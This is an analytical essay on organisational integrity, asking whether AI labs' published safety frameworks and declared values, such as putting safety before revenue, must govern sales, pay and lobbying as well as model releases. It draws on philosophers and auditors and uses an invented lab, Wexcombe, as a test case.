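# Organisational integrity and published safety commitments: must declared values shape everything an AI lab does?

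## What organisations declare, and what integrity means

An organisation has integrity when it reliably lives up to what it stands for. People use this idea to judge companies, charities, universities and government departments that publish missions, values and promises. It applies equally to AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, because several of them publish safety policies while selling products and competing with one another.

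Scholars do not agree on what integrity requires. Robinson, Cadzow and Kirby (2018), in *Investigating Integrity*, surveyed 40 journals in seven disciplines and found the word used to mean honesty, impartiality, the coherence of a system, the inviolability of a territory and the mere absence of corruption. In some of the empirical studies they read, researchers asked people to rate the integrity of managers or presidents without defining the term.

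There are three competing standards for an organisation's integrity. Under the matching standard, its activities need only match its stated aims and claimed values. Under the whole-organisation standard, its declared values must shape every function, including sales, finance, hiring and lobbying. The third standard gives priority to promises that other people rely on. All three start from what the organisation has declared, and there are different kinds of declaration.

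### Aims, values and commitments

A stated aim is what an organisation says it exists to do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says its mission is that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. In a post about its model Astra, it applied the same aim to a product, writing that it wants such models to reach the world "responsibly and broadly for the benefit of all humanity". Such an aim sets a direction but rules out very little, because a company could defend almost any launch or delay as a step towards it.

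A declared value is a general standard that an organisation says it holds, such as putting safety before speed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, includes two such values, "Safeguard against severe harms" and "Build trust". A value gives weight to a consideration across many decisions, usually without settling any one of them.

A commitment is a specific undertaking, explicit or implied, on which others may rely. Under its statement about severe harms, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. OpenAI defines "High" in cybersecurity as the ability either to develop working zero-day remote exploits (attacks through flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) against well-defended systems, or to meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions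 into companies or industrial sites. Unlike the mission, this commitment is specific enough for an outsider to identify the event that triggers the duty and the act that would breach it.

At the "Critical" threshold, which sits above "High", OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans a release. In August 2026 the company concluded that it could not rule out Astra reaching the Critical level for cybersecurity, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

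Even a commitment this specific leaves room for judgement, because someone must decide when a risk is "sufficiently" small. At OpenAI, a team of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations. The company's leadership makes the final decision, so OpenAI itself judges whether it has kept its commitment.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

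OpenAI's policy is a frontier safety framework, a published policy in which a developer links dangerous model capabilities to the safeguards it will apply. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first such policy followed that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 to publish one, four more joined later, and twelve had published one by December 2025.

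The developer starts from a threat model, a plausible path from something the model can do to severe harm. The most common threat models concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, then tests its models, trying to draw out their full ability so that it does not underestimate them. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must tighten security around its weights (the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run) and place stronger limits on what users can get it to do. If these safeguards are not ready, many developers commit to withholding the release, and some to stopping development.

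METR counted how many of the twelve policies contain each of nine elements.

| Element | What the developer undertakes | Policies (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | To name the abilities that would pose severe risk | 9 |
| Model weight security | To protect the model's parameters from theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | To limit misuse of the model | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | To withhold release if safeguards are not in place | 9 |
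| Conditions for halting development | To stop building if safeguards are not in place | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | To test without underestimating the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | To test at set points before and after release | 9 |
| Accountability | To set up internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updates | To revise the policy by a described procedure | 12 |

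The tally dates from December 2025 and covers a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. It also puts strong and weak wording in the same row. Meta wrote that if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Meta's wording is plainly a commitment in the sense above, while xAI's reads more like a description of its options. All twelve policies provide for their own revision, so each developer has kept some freedom to change what it promised.

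None of the nine elements deals with how a company pays its sales staff, whom it hires or what it tells legislators. A framework of this kind governs models, while the mission and values a lab publishes alongside it are about the company. Most of the disagreement about labs comes from this difference in scope.

### Whether an organisation can have integrity at all

Saying that a company made a promise may be only shorthand for saying that certain people in it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* discusses whether the everyday remark that BP harmed the environment in the Gulf of Mexico refers to BP or to individuals who worked there.

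The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 and 1984 that firms can be moral agents, because they have internal decision-making structures through which they cause events and act intentionally. He at first concluded that firms are full moral persons. Critics such as Thomas Donaldson replied that firms lack important human capacities, such as the ability to pursue their own happiness. French later withdrew the claim about personhood but kept the claim about agency.

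Christian List and Philip Pettit base their argument for group agency on a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma. A committee of three, for example, might be allowed to release a model only if the tests were sound and the safeguards work.

| | Were the tests sound? | Do the safeguards work? | Should we release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
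| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee must vote on each of the two conditions and follow the result, it releases the model, even though two of its three members think it should not. The decision is the committee's, and nobody could work it out by asking the members whether to release the model. List and Pettit infer that an organisation can be an agent in its own right, and that it can bear moral responsibility because it can make choices based on values.

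There are serious objections to treating corporations as morally responsible agents. Manuel Velasquez holds that corporations can act but bear no responsibility, because their members bring the actions about. Seumas Miller and David Rönnegard deny that corporations can form intentions. Their objection is strong if an intention is a mental state, but weaker if it is a plan. Amy Sepinwall argues that moral responsibility requires a capacity for emotion, which corporations lack. Other sceptics grant that a small committee can be an agent but doubt that a corporation of many thousands is one. That doubt is quite relevant to AI labs, because their research, sales and policy teams may each follow their own plan without sharing a common one.

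*An 'Institution-First' Conception of Public Integrity* (Kirby, 2021) sets out what an organisation needs before the word "integrity" can apply to it. Kirby writes about public institutions, but the account also applies to any body with defined roles, internal rules and a decision-making procedure. Such a body's intentions are policies that it can implement, and its purpose is a policy that sets the end for the others. It has dispositions because its present make-up means it will tend to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. It makes commitments through the people it has empowered to make them.

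Kirby goes further and says that organisations can have virtues, following T. Ryan Byerly and Meghan Byerly. On their definition, a group has a virtue to the extent that it is disposed to behave in the ways characteristic of that virtue. Anita Konzelmann Ziv and Sean Cordell reject collective virtue, and Kirby assumes that it is possible without trying to prove it.

Saying that a lab has integrity requires only a modest assumption about organisations. Even if a company has no emotions, it has a bonus scheme, signed undertakings and a tendency to act in certain ways under pressure. Someone who rejects collective virtue can take "this lab has integrity" to mean that its rules and its people together reliably produce conduct that lives up to its declarations. John Hasnas, who thinks very little depends on whether firms are morally responsible, worries mainly that blaming and punishing a firm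 harms innocent people. His worry is a reason to be careful about sanctions, but it doesn't help an outsider decide whether to rely on the firm's word.

### Personal integrity and the consistent villain

Accounts of organisational integrity borrow from accounts of personal integrity, which start from two intuitions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* describes. The first is that integrity is a formal relation a person has to themselves, in which the parts of the self fit together and conduct fits the whole. "Formal" means that an observer can identify the relation without judging whether the things related are good. Strength of will is formal in this way, since one can see that a person carried out a hard intention without approving of the intention. The second is that integrity has moral limits, so some conduct disqualifies a person from having it, however well that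 conduct fits their outlook.

Harry Frankfurt developed a detailed version of the formal idea. People have desires, and also desires about which of their desires should move them. A person who resolves the conflicts among these desires and fully endorses the result is "wholehearted", and on one view integrity is the same thing as wholeheartedness.

Consistency alone does not seem to be enough for integrity. A used-car seller who is devoted to getting as much money as possible for every car, and lies blatantly to close deals, can be entirely consistent, yet few of us would call the seller a model of integrity. Similarly, Lynne McFall observes that nobody can say with a straight face that John is a man of "uncommon integrity" who lets neither friendship nor justice nor truth stand in the way of getting rich. Her explanation is that a man who rules nothing out has no principle to betray, so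 he has no integrity to lose. This explanation is not conclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* replies that the ruthless seeker of wealth does seem to have a core, "albeit a nasty one", with some actions ruled out on principle.

Philosophers who add moral limits disagree about how strict to make them. Elizabeth Ashford's "objective integrity" requires a sure grasp of one's real moral obligations. That excludes villains, but it also stops anyone from saying that an opponent is wrong and still a person of integrity, which is often why people use the word. Mark Halfon requires only a sincere and intellectually careful pursuit of what is best. He accepts that a genocidal Nazi could in principle qualify, though he thinks it very unlikely. An intermediate proposal requires that those judging a person find their moral outlook intelligible and defensible, even if they think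 it mistaken. McFall instead separates personal integrity from moral integrity, and would grant some people the first but not the second.

A company could declare that revenue comes before everything and run its research, hiring, sales and lobbying accordingly. It would meet both the matching standard and the whole-organisation standard, because its declared value shapes every function. But applying a value in more departments does not make it a good value. Any standard based only on consistency therefore needs a separate moral limit, at least a ban on deceiving the people an organisation deals with.

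Few people object when an AI lab declares that safety outranks revenue, so the argument is mostly about how much of the lab's work that value must shape. The moral limit still matters, because a lab could also become consistent by deleting the value from its website, which hardly seems like a gain in integrity.

### An invented lab, and the question it raises

Wexcombe is an invented AI lab whose website declares that safety has priority over revenue. It has also published a cyber-capability threshold. If a model can develop working attacks on well-defended systems, Wexcombe will not release it until adequate safeguards are in place. The researchers test each model and hold back any that crosses the threshold. But the sales staff earn bonuses when models come out early, and the policy team opposes a bill that would require independent audits of safety frameworks.

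Nobody at Wexcombe has broken the published threshold. If there is a complaint against the lab, it is that two of its functions work against a value it says it holds. The central question is whether integrity requires an organisation only to keep its specific commitments, or also to let its declared values govern the functions those commitments don't cover. A related question is which should give way when a commitment and the wider purpose conflict.

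The answer matters most to people who cannot see inside the organisation. Robinson and colleagues conclude that integrity should be a rational basis for trust, and Kirby takes trustworthiness to mean reliability with respect to one's commitments. But people rely on different declarations. A hospital whose computers could be attacked with a dangerous model's help needs Wexcombe to keep to its threshold, and may not care how the company pays its sales staff. An engineer who turned down better pay elsewhere because Wexcombe said that safety comes first has relied on that declared value. A legislator who votes against compulsory audits because labs already publish frameworks has relied on both the threshold and the good faith of the company that enforces it.

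All of them also have to guess about the future. Breakey, Cadman and Sampford, whose work Robinson and colleagues review, distinguish consistency-integrity, which is whether an agent's acts accord with its claimed values, from coherence-integrity, the lasting qualities that enable it to live up to them. Wexcombe's record on the threshold is evidence of how its researchers have acted so far, and the bonus scheme is evidence of the pressure they will face when a model crosses that threshold just before a large contract is due.

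## Matching conduct to stated aims

The matching standard is the least demanding of the three. An observer applies it by comparing what an organisation does with what it has said about itself. Robinson and colleagues found versions of this idea in several disciplines. Many of the writers they reviewed treat integrity as the extent to which actions or outcomes match stated intentions, purposes or values.

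An organisation's acts can match its declarations in two senses. On the non-contradiction reading, it is enough that the acts do not contradict the values the organisation claims. On the pursuit reading, the acts must be done to pursue its stated purpose.

An organisation can avoid contradicting its claimed values and still fail to pursue its purpose. In a 2018 working paper, Kirby uses an example from the television comedy *Yes Minister*, a new hospital with 500 staff, none of them medical, because cutbacks came before it could hire doctors or nurses. If the hospital claims to value honesty, courtesy and careful accounts, its clerks could live up to all three every day without treating a single patient. Kirby adds that such a hospital also breaks an implicit commitment to spend public money wisely, so it passes on the non-contradiction reading only if we count its express claims alone.

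Kirby's drug squad is the opposite case. Its officers disregard law and procedure, and they succeed in curbing a drug gang. They are pursuing their purpose, but if the force says it respects the law, their conduct contradicts that claim. An AI lab could fail in either way. It might avoid everything it has promised not to do while doing little to develop the safe technology it says it exists to build, or it might work hard on that technology and break its promises in the process.

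### Versions of the standard

*Conceptualizing Personal and Institutional Integrity* (Breakey, Cadman and Sampford, 2015) gives the clearest statement of the non-contradiction reading, which it calls consistency-integrity. It also describes coherence-integrity and a third kind, context-integrity, which is whether an agent's surroundings help it live up to its values. An observer can therefore say that a company acted inconsistently and also that its market made consistency very hard.

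An institution's claimed values come from what Breakey and colleagues call a public institutional justification, an account of why the public should support the institution or at least tolerate it. As Kirby reports their view, the institution's own members or representatives choose the account. They must ask hard questions about what the institution is worth and what it values, answer honestly in public, and then live by the answers. Because the account has to include the institution's reason for existing, its purpose becomes one of the things it claims. An institution that did nothing about that purpose would therefore be hard to call consistent, so the two readings differ less.

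In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) count integrity as one of three criteria for the legitimacy of bodies such as the United Nations and the World Trade Organization. An institution fails this criterion if there is "a pattern of egregious disparity" between its performance and its self-proclaimed procedures or major goals, so a minor or isolated lapse is not enough.

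Buchanan and Keohane's main example is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under strict controls in the 1990s to pay for food imports. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and 3,614 companies sold it $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods. More than half of the companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. Buchanan and Keohane thought the most damning charge was that neither the Security Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office followed the UN's own accountability procedures. They also cite Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund applied its lending standards inconsistently in the 1990s and relaxed enforcement for countries with rich and powerful patrons.

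Buchanan and Keohane apply the test to what an institution's arrangements will tend to do, as well as to what it has done. They would presume an institution illegitimate if its practices predictably undermine the goals it uses to justify its existence. For example, the Security Council acknowledges stopping large-scale violations of basic human rights as one of its chief goals, so it counts against the Council if its way of making decisions leaves it unable to stop them.

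Two other philosophers put the emphasis on results. Daniel Wueste, whom Kirby quotes, held in 2005 that an institution maintains its integrity through "the effective realization of an institutional purpose" and by complying with the norms intrinsic to its kind of work. Gillian Brock, in *Institutional Integrity, Corruption, and Taxation*, treats institutional corruption as the erosion of integrity in one or more dimensions. Kirby lists her four conditions for integrity:

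- the institution achieves its purposes effectively and equitably;
- it does not improperly depend on other parties or promote their interests;
- public confidence in it is therefore appropriate;
- that confidence can survive appropriate tests of transparency and accountability.

Erhard and Jensen (2014), in *Putting Integrity Into Finance*, start from the dictionary sense of integrity as being whole and unbroken. A bicycle wheel has integrity if all its parts are in working order. A person or a corporation has it if their word is whole, meaning that they honour it. Jensen (2009) explains in *The High Value of Integrity* that someone who cannot keep a promise still honours it if they tell everyone involved as soon as they know and clean up any mess they have caused.

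Erhard and Jensen present their account of integrity as a theory about cause and effect, with no moral content. Integrity, they argue, is necessary and sufficient for an organisation to work as well as it can, and working well is necessary for performing well, so performance falls as integrity falls. The evidence is thin. By 2014 they had run no large-scale studies. They cited one statistical study of students and otherwise relied on their own experience and on feedback, which they describe as non-random, from people who had taken or taught their courses. They also disclose that they benefit financially from some of the consulting and training firms that use their ideas.

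Their definition can be useful even if the claim about performance is wrong, because it covers what an organisation should do when it is about to break its word. A lab that promised to publish test results in March, and learns in February that it can't, should say so in February and help anyone who had planned around the date. But this only works where someone can repair the damage, so it suits promises about dates and payments much better than promises about severe harm. If a lab releases a dangerous model after giving fair warning, and attackers use it to destroy a hospital's records, the lab can't undo the damage.

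### The case for matching

The case for the matching standard is that outsiders can check whether conduct matches stated aims, that the standard allows different functions to have different norms, and that it does not hold an organisation to values it never claimed.

To check whether an institution's conduct matches its stated aims, an outsider needs only the declaration and a record of conduct. They don't have to decide what justice or safety ultimately requires, which helps when people disagree about both. The record is often hard to get, however. Buchanan and Keohane note that an institution may withhold the facts, make them too costly to obtain, or present them in a form outsiders can't understand. They suggest counting a persistent refusal to cooperate against the institution, because it is easier to find out that it is ignoring requests for information than to find out whether it is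 breaking its own procedures. Similarly, outsiders can check a lab's public conduct directly but must mostly infer what happens inside. They may be unable to tell whether it tested a model properly, but they can see whether it published the results it said it would publish.

The premise also fits the non-contradiction reading better than the pursuit reading. Kirby requires an institution to pursue its purpose because it is its purpose, so acting in line with it by coincidence doesn't count. He cites Marcus Agnafors's example of an official who decides how to implement a policy by watching what his pet rabbit eats. Even if the results were good, the official would not be pursuing the policy's purpose, and someone who saw only the results couldn't know that. Kirby takes an institution's motive to be the reason its decision-makers treat as decisive, and he expects it to show when the purpose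 conflicts with self-interest, but outsiders may have to wait a long time for such a conflict.

The second premise is about differences between jobs. Robinson and colleagues found separate accounts of integrity for police officers, judges, prison staff and lawyers. A barrister can properly argue only one side of a case, but a judge cannot. A salesperson may likewise dwell on a product's merits in a way that a safety tester may not. On the non-contradiction reading, both can have integrity, provided nothing they do contradicts the company's claims. This reading also places few limits on motives. In a working paper, Kirby thinks it acceptable for a judge to turn up to work only for the money, as long as money plays no part in her rulings. By the same reasoning, a sales commission is a problem only if it affects a decision about safety.

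The pursuit reading gives each function much less freedom. Kirby argues that the different parts of an institution will interpret its rules differently and compete for its resources, and that only a relatively clear common purpose can resolve these conflicts reliably. He expects public officials to use their discretion to serve the institution's overall purpose, not only their own section. Applying the pursuit reading to companies therefore means accepting that every function has some obligation to serve the company's purpose. This is close to the whole-organisation standard, although the obligation comes from a purpose rather than a declared value.

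The third premise draws on what Buchanan and Keohane call "duty dumping", the mistake of assuming that an institution has a duty simply because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. They object that the duty has no support and that assigning it distracts people from working out how to share the burden fairly. For example, a wealthy AI lab could pay to retrain workers who lose their jobs to its products. It doesn't follow that the lab has a duty to pay, or that it lacks integrity if it refuses, unless it said it would pay.

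Buchanan and Keohane were writing about duties of justice, though, and they hold every institution to a minimum of respect for human rights, whatever it has declared. So the third premise shows only that neglecting an unclaimed duty is a different fault from lacking integrity, though it might well be a worse one.

Together, the premises make a good case for matching as a test for outsiders to use, but a much weaker case that matching is all integrity requires. It helps that the test is easy to apply, but some of what makes an organisation trustworthy may be hard to see from outside. The third premise also does not help an organisation like Wexcombe, the invented lab, which did claim that safety has priority over revenue.

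### Declaring little, and choosing what counts

An organisation can meet the matching standard by declaring very little. One lab might declare that safety outranks revenue in everything it does, and live up to this in nine decisions out of ten. Another might declare only that it will obey the law, and always do so. The second lab matches its declarations better, although most people would prefer the first. The standard also gives every lab a reason to declare less, since a lab that has said nothing about lobbying cannot contradict itself by lobbying.

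The second lab has misled nobody, which counts in its favour. A hospital that reads the lab's declarations knows not to rely on the lab for more than lawful behaviour. But people usually call an organisation trustworthy to recommend relying on it, and a lab that perfectly matches an almost empty declaration gives them very little to rely on.

Breakey and colleagues have a better reply, because on their account an institution must answer hard questions about itself in public. An institution that stays silent has given no justification, so it cannot pass by living up to one. But this adds a duty to declare aims, which does not follow from the idea that conduct should match stated aims.

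Staying silent about its aims protects a lab less on the pursuit reading. Kirby requires an institution to have a relatively clear purpose, and he calls one with no collective purpose an "institutional cipher". A cipher would pass on the non-contradiction reading, because it has no purpose to be diverted from, but it would fail on the pursuit reading. A clear purpose can still be modest, though. "We exist to earn a return for our shareholders" is clear, and a lab that adopted it would have little trouble matching it.

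I think the objection refutes the claim that integrity requires only matching conduct to stated aims. Matching is still one part of integrity, provided that anyone who reports a good match also reports how much the organisation declared.

An organisation with broad declared values can still try to choose which of its activities are judged against them. A reviewer who looked only at the IMF's loans to countries without powerful allies might have found nothing wrong. Wexcombe could invite outsiders to inspect its release decisions, where its record is clean, and treat sales and lobbying as separate. The test of egregious disparity offers only partial protection, because someone still has to decide which conduct to include in the pattern.

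The wording of the declaration is a better guide to what it covers. "Our research team will test every model" applies only to the research team, but "Safety has priority over revenue" has no such limit, so the company can't later exempt its sales department without rewriting the sentence to declare less.

### Wicked aims, luck and blameless failure

An organisation's conduct can match a wicked aim as closely as a good one, as a consistent villain's does. Writers on integrity disagree about where to put the moral limit that stops such conduct from counting as integrity.

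Erhard and Jensen leave the limit out on purpose, since they see nothing inherently good about being whole. Jensen's definition of an organisation's integrity, as reproduced in Chip Wilson's *Appendix 2*, seems to restore some of it by also requiring that the organisation hide nothing, deceive nobody and violate no contracts. Brock makes the limit part of integrity by requiring an institution to achieve its purposes equitably. Kirby thinks this is too strict, because a tax office that lawfully carries out an unjust tax policy can still have integrity. He requires legitimacy instead, meaning that the institution must have the right to do what it does. Breakey and colleagues use community values to set the limit, and Kirby replies that a majority may tolerate an institution that oppresses a minority.

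Buchanan and Keohane treat integrity and "minimal moral acceptability" as separate criteria, so an institution that persistently violates the least controversial human rights fails the moral criterion however much integrity it has. This separation seems best for companies too, because an observer can say that a company does exactly what it declares, and that what it declares is wicked, without arguing over the word "integrity". Kirby's alternative doesn't transfer easily to companies because he defines legitimacy as a right to rule. He accepts in his working paper that an account of business integrity would probably need a different concept.

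Luck is a problem for any version of the requirement to match conduct to stated aims that is based on results. If a lab releases a model without proper safeguards and nobody happens to misuse it, the lab has achieved a safe release but deserves no credit for it.

Failure can be equally misleading about an institution's integrity, which is Kirby's main objection to Brock and Wueste. A research institute may set out to cure a disease that turns out to be incurable. An army may defend its country bravely and still lose to an overwhelming enemy. Some purposes, such as the proper administration of law, are never completed, and others go unachieved because of an outside shock or a lack of money. Institutions are not necessarily to blame for these failures, and Kirby thinks integrity has to depend on things they are responsible for. He therefore requires an institution to pursue its purpose rather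 than achieve it. He adds that the pursuit must be efficient, because an institution can also pursue its purpose badly, or pursue it well only because it is easy.

The change makes sense for AI labs, whose missions often refer to all of humanity. No single company can guarantee an outcome for all of humanity, since a rival might cause the disaster the company was trying to prevent.

An institution may lose support even when it fails through no fault of its own. For example, people can admire a failing regulator's efforts and still want to replace it. *Institutional Integrity* (2022), a later defence of the pursuit view, argues that an institution's integrity is the strongest reason citizens owe it support. Buchanan and Keohane, by contrast, think that an institution undermines its claim to rule if it can't do the job that justified creating it, and they treat this as separate from integrity.

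It is hard in practice to judge whether an organisation pursues its goals, because any organisation can say it tried, but its results are useful evidence. If an institution repeatedly falls far short of its goals, Buchanan and Keohane infer that its key people are either untrustworthy or grossly incompetent, and that it has no means of correcting them. A single failure would not support that inference. Outsiders can also check whether an institution's arrangements predictably undermine its goals. This check is more useful for dangerous technology because it can be done before any harm occurs.

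### Wexcombe under both readings

On the non-contradiction reading, Wexcombe plainly passes as far as its published threshold is concerned, since it has never broken it.

Wexcombe's declared value, that safety has priority over revenue, is less straightforward to judge. It applies when the two conflict, and so far safety has come first whenever a model crossed the threshold. The bonuses for early release give the sales staff a reason to want the opposite result, but they contradict the value only if they have led someone to shorten a test or push a doubtful model through. I would pass Wexcombe on this point, though without much confidence, because an outsider would struggle to find out whether anyone had shortened a test.

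Whether the lobbying contradicts the value depends on why the policy team opposes compulsory audits. The company can oppose the bill and still put safety first if it believes the audits would make it easier for thieves to copy its models. But if it believes the audits would make its models safer and opposes them because they would delay sales, it is putting revenue ahead of safety and contradicting its stated value.

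The pursuit reading requires a declared purpose, and Wexcombe has so far declared only a priority. Suppose its website also says that the company exists to make powerful AI safe. The researchers are clearly pursuing that purpose. The bonus scheme is harder to defend, since it rewards speed whether or not the model is safe. Wexcombe could pay the same bonuses only for models that pass every test, whatever the date. As long as it chooses not to, it isn't pursuing its purpose as well as it could, so it falls short on this reading even though nothing has gone wrong.

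Whether the lobbying fits Wexcombe's stated aims again depends on the company's reason for it. Brock's fourth condition suggests that Wexcombe could test this by publishing its full case against the bill. If hospitals and legislators would trust the company less after reading its real reason, the policy team is probably not working towards safer AI.

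## Values that shape every function

A lab can keep every promise it has made about its models while its sales, finance and lobbying teams work against the value behind those promises. Supporters of the whole-organisation standard think such a lab lacks integrity, because an organisation's declared values must shape every function. *Organizational Integrity and Moral Climates* states the standard briefly: "In an organization with integrity, core values govern corporate activity." It also requires an organisation's purposes to be morally justified.

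The word "govern" could mean several things, and some of them make the standard much more convincing than others.

### The main statements of the standard

The sociologist Philip Selznick, in *Leadership in Administration* (1957), gave an organisation's leader three tasks: define its mission, build values that reinforce it, and develop a "distinctive competence" for carrying it out. A distinctive competence is something an organisation does unusually well because of how it has trained and organised its people. AcaWiki's *Leadership in administration* gives his definition of institutionalising, which is to "infuse with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand". A fire station, for example, needs vehicles, hoses and people who can use them. It becomes an institution in Selznick's sense when the crew also care about being ready and check the hoses without being told to.

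In *Educating for Moral Competence*, Winston draws on Selznick to explain why people regard some institutions as legitimate. People want to see that an institution's success comes from a capacity it has built, not from chance.

Another work on Selznick, *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*, describes organisations as both technical bodies with economic goals and value-laden bodies whose other goals come from their members and their role in society. It presents these two sides as deeply intertwined. If that is right, a company can't leave its values to an ethics office and treat finance as purely technical.

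Paine (1994), in *Managing for Organizational Integrity*, turned a similar idea into advice for managers. A compliance strategy aims to prevent lawbreaking, mainly through rules, monitoring and penalties. An integrity strategy also aims to prevent lawbreaking, but it makes managers responsible for ethical behaviour as well. The company defines its guiding values and aspirations, then builds them into its daily operations. Paine writes that ethics then becomes the "governing ethos" of the organisation rather than a "burdensome constraint".

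One of Paine's cases is the American retailer Sears. In 1992 consumers and the attorneys general of more than 40 states accused its car repair centres of misleading customers and selling them parts and services they didn't need. Sears had given its service advisers sales quotas and paid them commission. A rule against unnecessary brake jobs would have left in place a pay scheme that rewarded advisers for selling them.

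American law moved in a similar direction, as Painter-Morland, Pouryousefi and colleagues recount in *Sharing Vocabularies*. The federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 encouraged companies to set up compliance programmes, which could earn them a lower fine or help them avoid prosecution. After a series of corporate scandals, the sentencing commission revised the guidelines in 2004. It added "ethics" wherever the text had mentioned only "compliance" and stressed that companies should promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct.

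The same idea appears in philosophy as coherence-integrity, which Breakey and colleagues locate in an agent's lasting qualities. Someone who has told the truth all year only because nobody asked an awkward question has acted consistently with a claim to honesty, but may not have an honest character. A company's nearest equivalent to character includes its pay scheme, its promotion rules and who can overrule whom. To judge whether the company will keep acting consistently, an observer therefore has to look at functions where nothing has gone wrong yet.

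New Zealand's Auditor-General, who audits the country's public bodies, extends the demand explicitly to money. The Office of the Auditor-General's *About integrity* requires public organisations to make their spending and use of resources, as well as the actions of their staff, consistent with their values, purpose and duties. It lists four qualities of organisational integrity:

- the organisation has a clear shared purpose;
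- it gives priority to proper processes alongside performance;
- it is able to keep its commitments and has a record of doing so;
- a robust accountability mechanism supports the other three.

The Office of the Auditor-General uses the term "integrity gap" for any difference between the culture an organisation describes in its vision, values and policies and the way its people behave. *Part 2* of a later version of the Office's framework recommends embedding values in an organisation's culture "so integrity becomes part of everything the organisation does". The framework is guidance for bodies that spend public money, which owe the public more than most companies do. It shows that an official auditor considers the whole-organisation standard workable, but not that private companies must meet it.

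### Three senses of "shape"

A declared value can shape a function in three senses. This division is the reference's own and does not come from the writers above.

- **Goal:** the function exists to advance the value.
- **Limit:** the function has a goal of its own, but may not pursue it in ways that violate the value.
- **Non-undermining:** the function must not make it harder for the rest of the organisation to live up to the value.

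Suppose a hospital says that patient safety comes first, and consider what this means for the office that buys its supplies.

| Sense | What the purchasing office must do |
|---|---|
| Goal | Choose every purchase to make patients as safe as possible |
| Limit | Look for low prices, but never buy gloves that fail safety tests |
| Non-undermining | Avoid ordering so few gloves that nurses have to reuse them |

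The example shows why the limit and non-undermining senses need separate names. An office that buys only approved gloves violates no limit, but it still puts patients at risk if it buys too few for the nurses.

The whole-organisation standard is least plausible in the goal sense. Most functions serve a value best by doing their own work well. An accountant who aimed at safety instead of accuracy might hide the cost of a safety project to protect it, and the directors would then decide using false figures. An organisation also usually declares several values, and its purchasing office can't treat patient safety, thrift and respect for the environment each as its overriding goal.

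People can care about a value without making it the goal of their work. A shopkeeper who would be ashamed to cheat a customer still opens the shop to earn a living. Paine's governing ethos probably requires only that a sales or finance team believe in the limits it observes in the same way, although her contrast between an ethos and a constraint may seem to require the goal sense.

In the limit sense, the standard is hard to reject. If a company says that safety has priority over revenue, then its sales department may not put revenue before safety. But a limit covers only what a function itself does. At Sears, the people who set the quotas did not sell brakes themselves, so they could have fully obeyed a rule against selling unnecessary repairs while making it very tempting for others to break it.

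The non-undermining sense covers the people who set the quotas, but it could easily cover too much. Nearly everything an organisation does has some effect on its values, if only because advertising uses money that could have gone to testing. The sense becomes usable if we count only predictable, substantial effects that the organisation could reasonably remove. People will still disagree about what is substantial, but they will be arguing about a particular pay scheme or budget rule rather than everything the organisation does.

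### The argument and its premises

The argument for the whole-organisation standard has three premises:

1. Organisations declare their values without limiting them to particular functions.
2. Functions affect one another through money and incentives.
3. Only values that an organisation has embedded in its daily work last under pressure.

If all of these are true, an organisation that reliably lives up to its declared values must let them shape every function.

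The premise about scope is often true of a declaration's wording, as it is of Wexcombe's declaration about safety and revenue. But readers understand a sentence partly from its context. A restaurant that says "Freshness comes first" is telling diners about its food, and nobody expects the payroll clerk to do anything about it. If the clerk paid the chef a bonus for using up old fish, though, diners would have good reason to complain. An unlimited declaration therefore supports the limit and non-undermining senses, but gives almost no support to the goal sense, because readers don't expect every employee to work towards the value.

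Sears is good evidence that functions affect one another, since its pay scheme gave advisers a reason to mislead drivers. Even departments that exist to promote values can work separately. Painter-Morland and colleagues describe companies whose internal ethics programmes had little connection to their social responsibility programmes, which dealt with the outside world. They distinguish vertical alignment, in which lower-level decisions fit the strategy set at the top, from horizontal alignment, in which functions fit one another. A company can have vertical alignment without horizontal alignment. For example, if its strategy is to test thoroughly and grow fast, the testers and the sales team can both follow it and still obstruct each other.

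But the strength of these effects varies widely. A commission scheme can change what staff tell customers, while the choice of canteen supplier probably doesn't affect safety. Effects can also be good. For example, sales revenue pays the safety researchers' wages. The premise is a reason to examine every function, but not to assume that each one matters. It is also not obvious that closer alignment always improves conduct. Painter-Morland and colleagues identify this as an implicit assumption in recent research, and they propose a model for companies to use rather than a test of whether alignment works.

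The premise about pressure is too strong. Paine claims only that integrity strategies can help prevent damaging lapses, and the evidence on whether embedded values change behaviour is mixed and needs separate treatment. Some controls also work on people who don't share the value. If a medicine cabinet needs two keys, it stays shut even when one keyholder is dishonest. But a company's leaders can usually remove an internal control when it becomes expensive, and they are more likely to keep it if they and their staff care about what it protects.

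Controls and embedded values make up for each other's weaknesses. The Office of the Auditor-General recommends combining them, because people who rely on compliance alone may follow the rules without asking whether a decision fits the organisation's purpose. Painter-Morland and colleagues report that more mature ethics programmes tend to combine values with compliance, while young ones tend to emphasise legal compliance. They also cite a study in which more than half of the programmes were mainly reactive, so many companies with ethics departments still fall well short of what Paine recommended.

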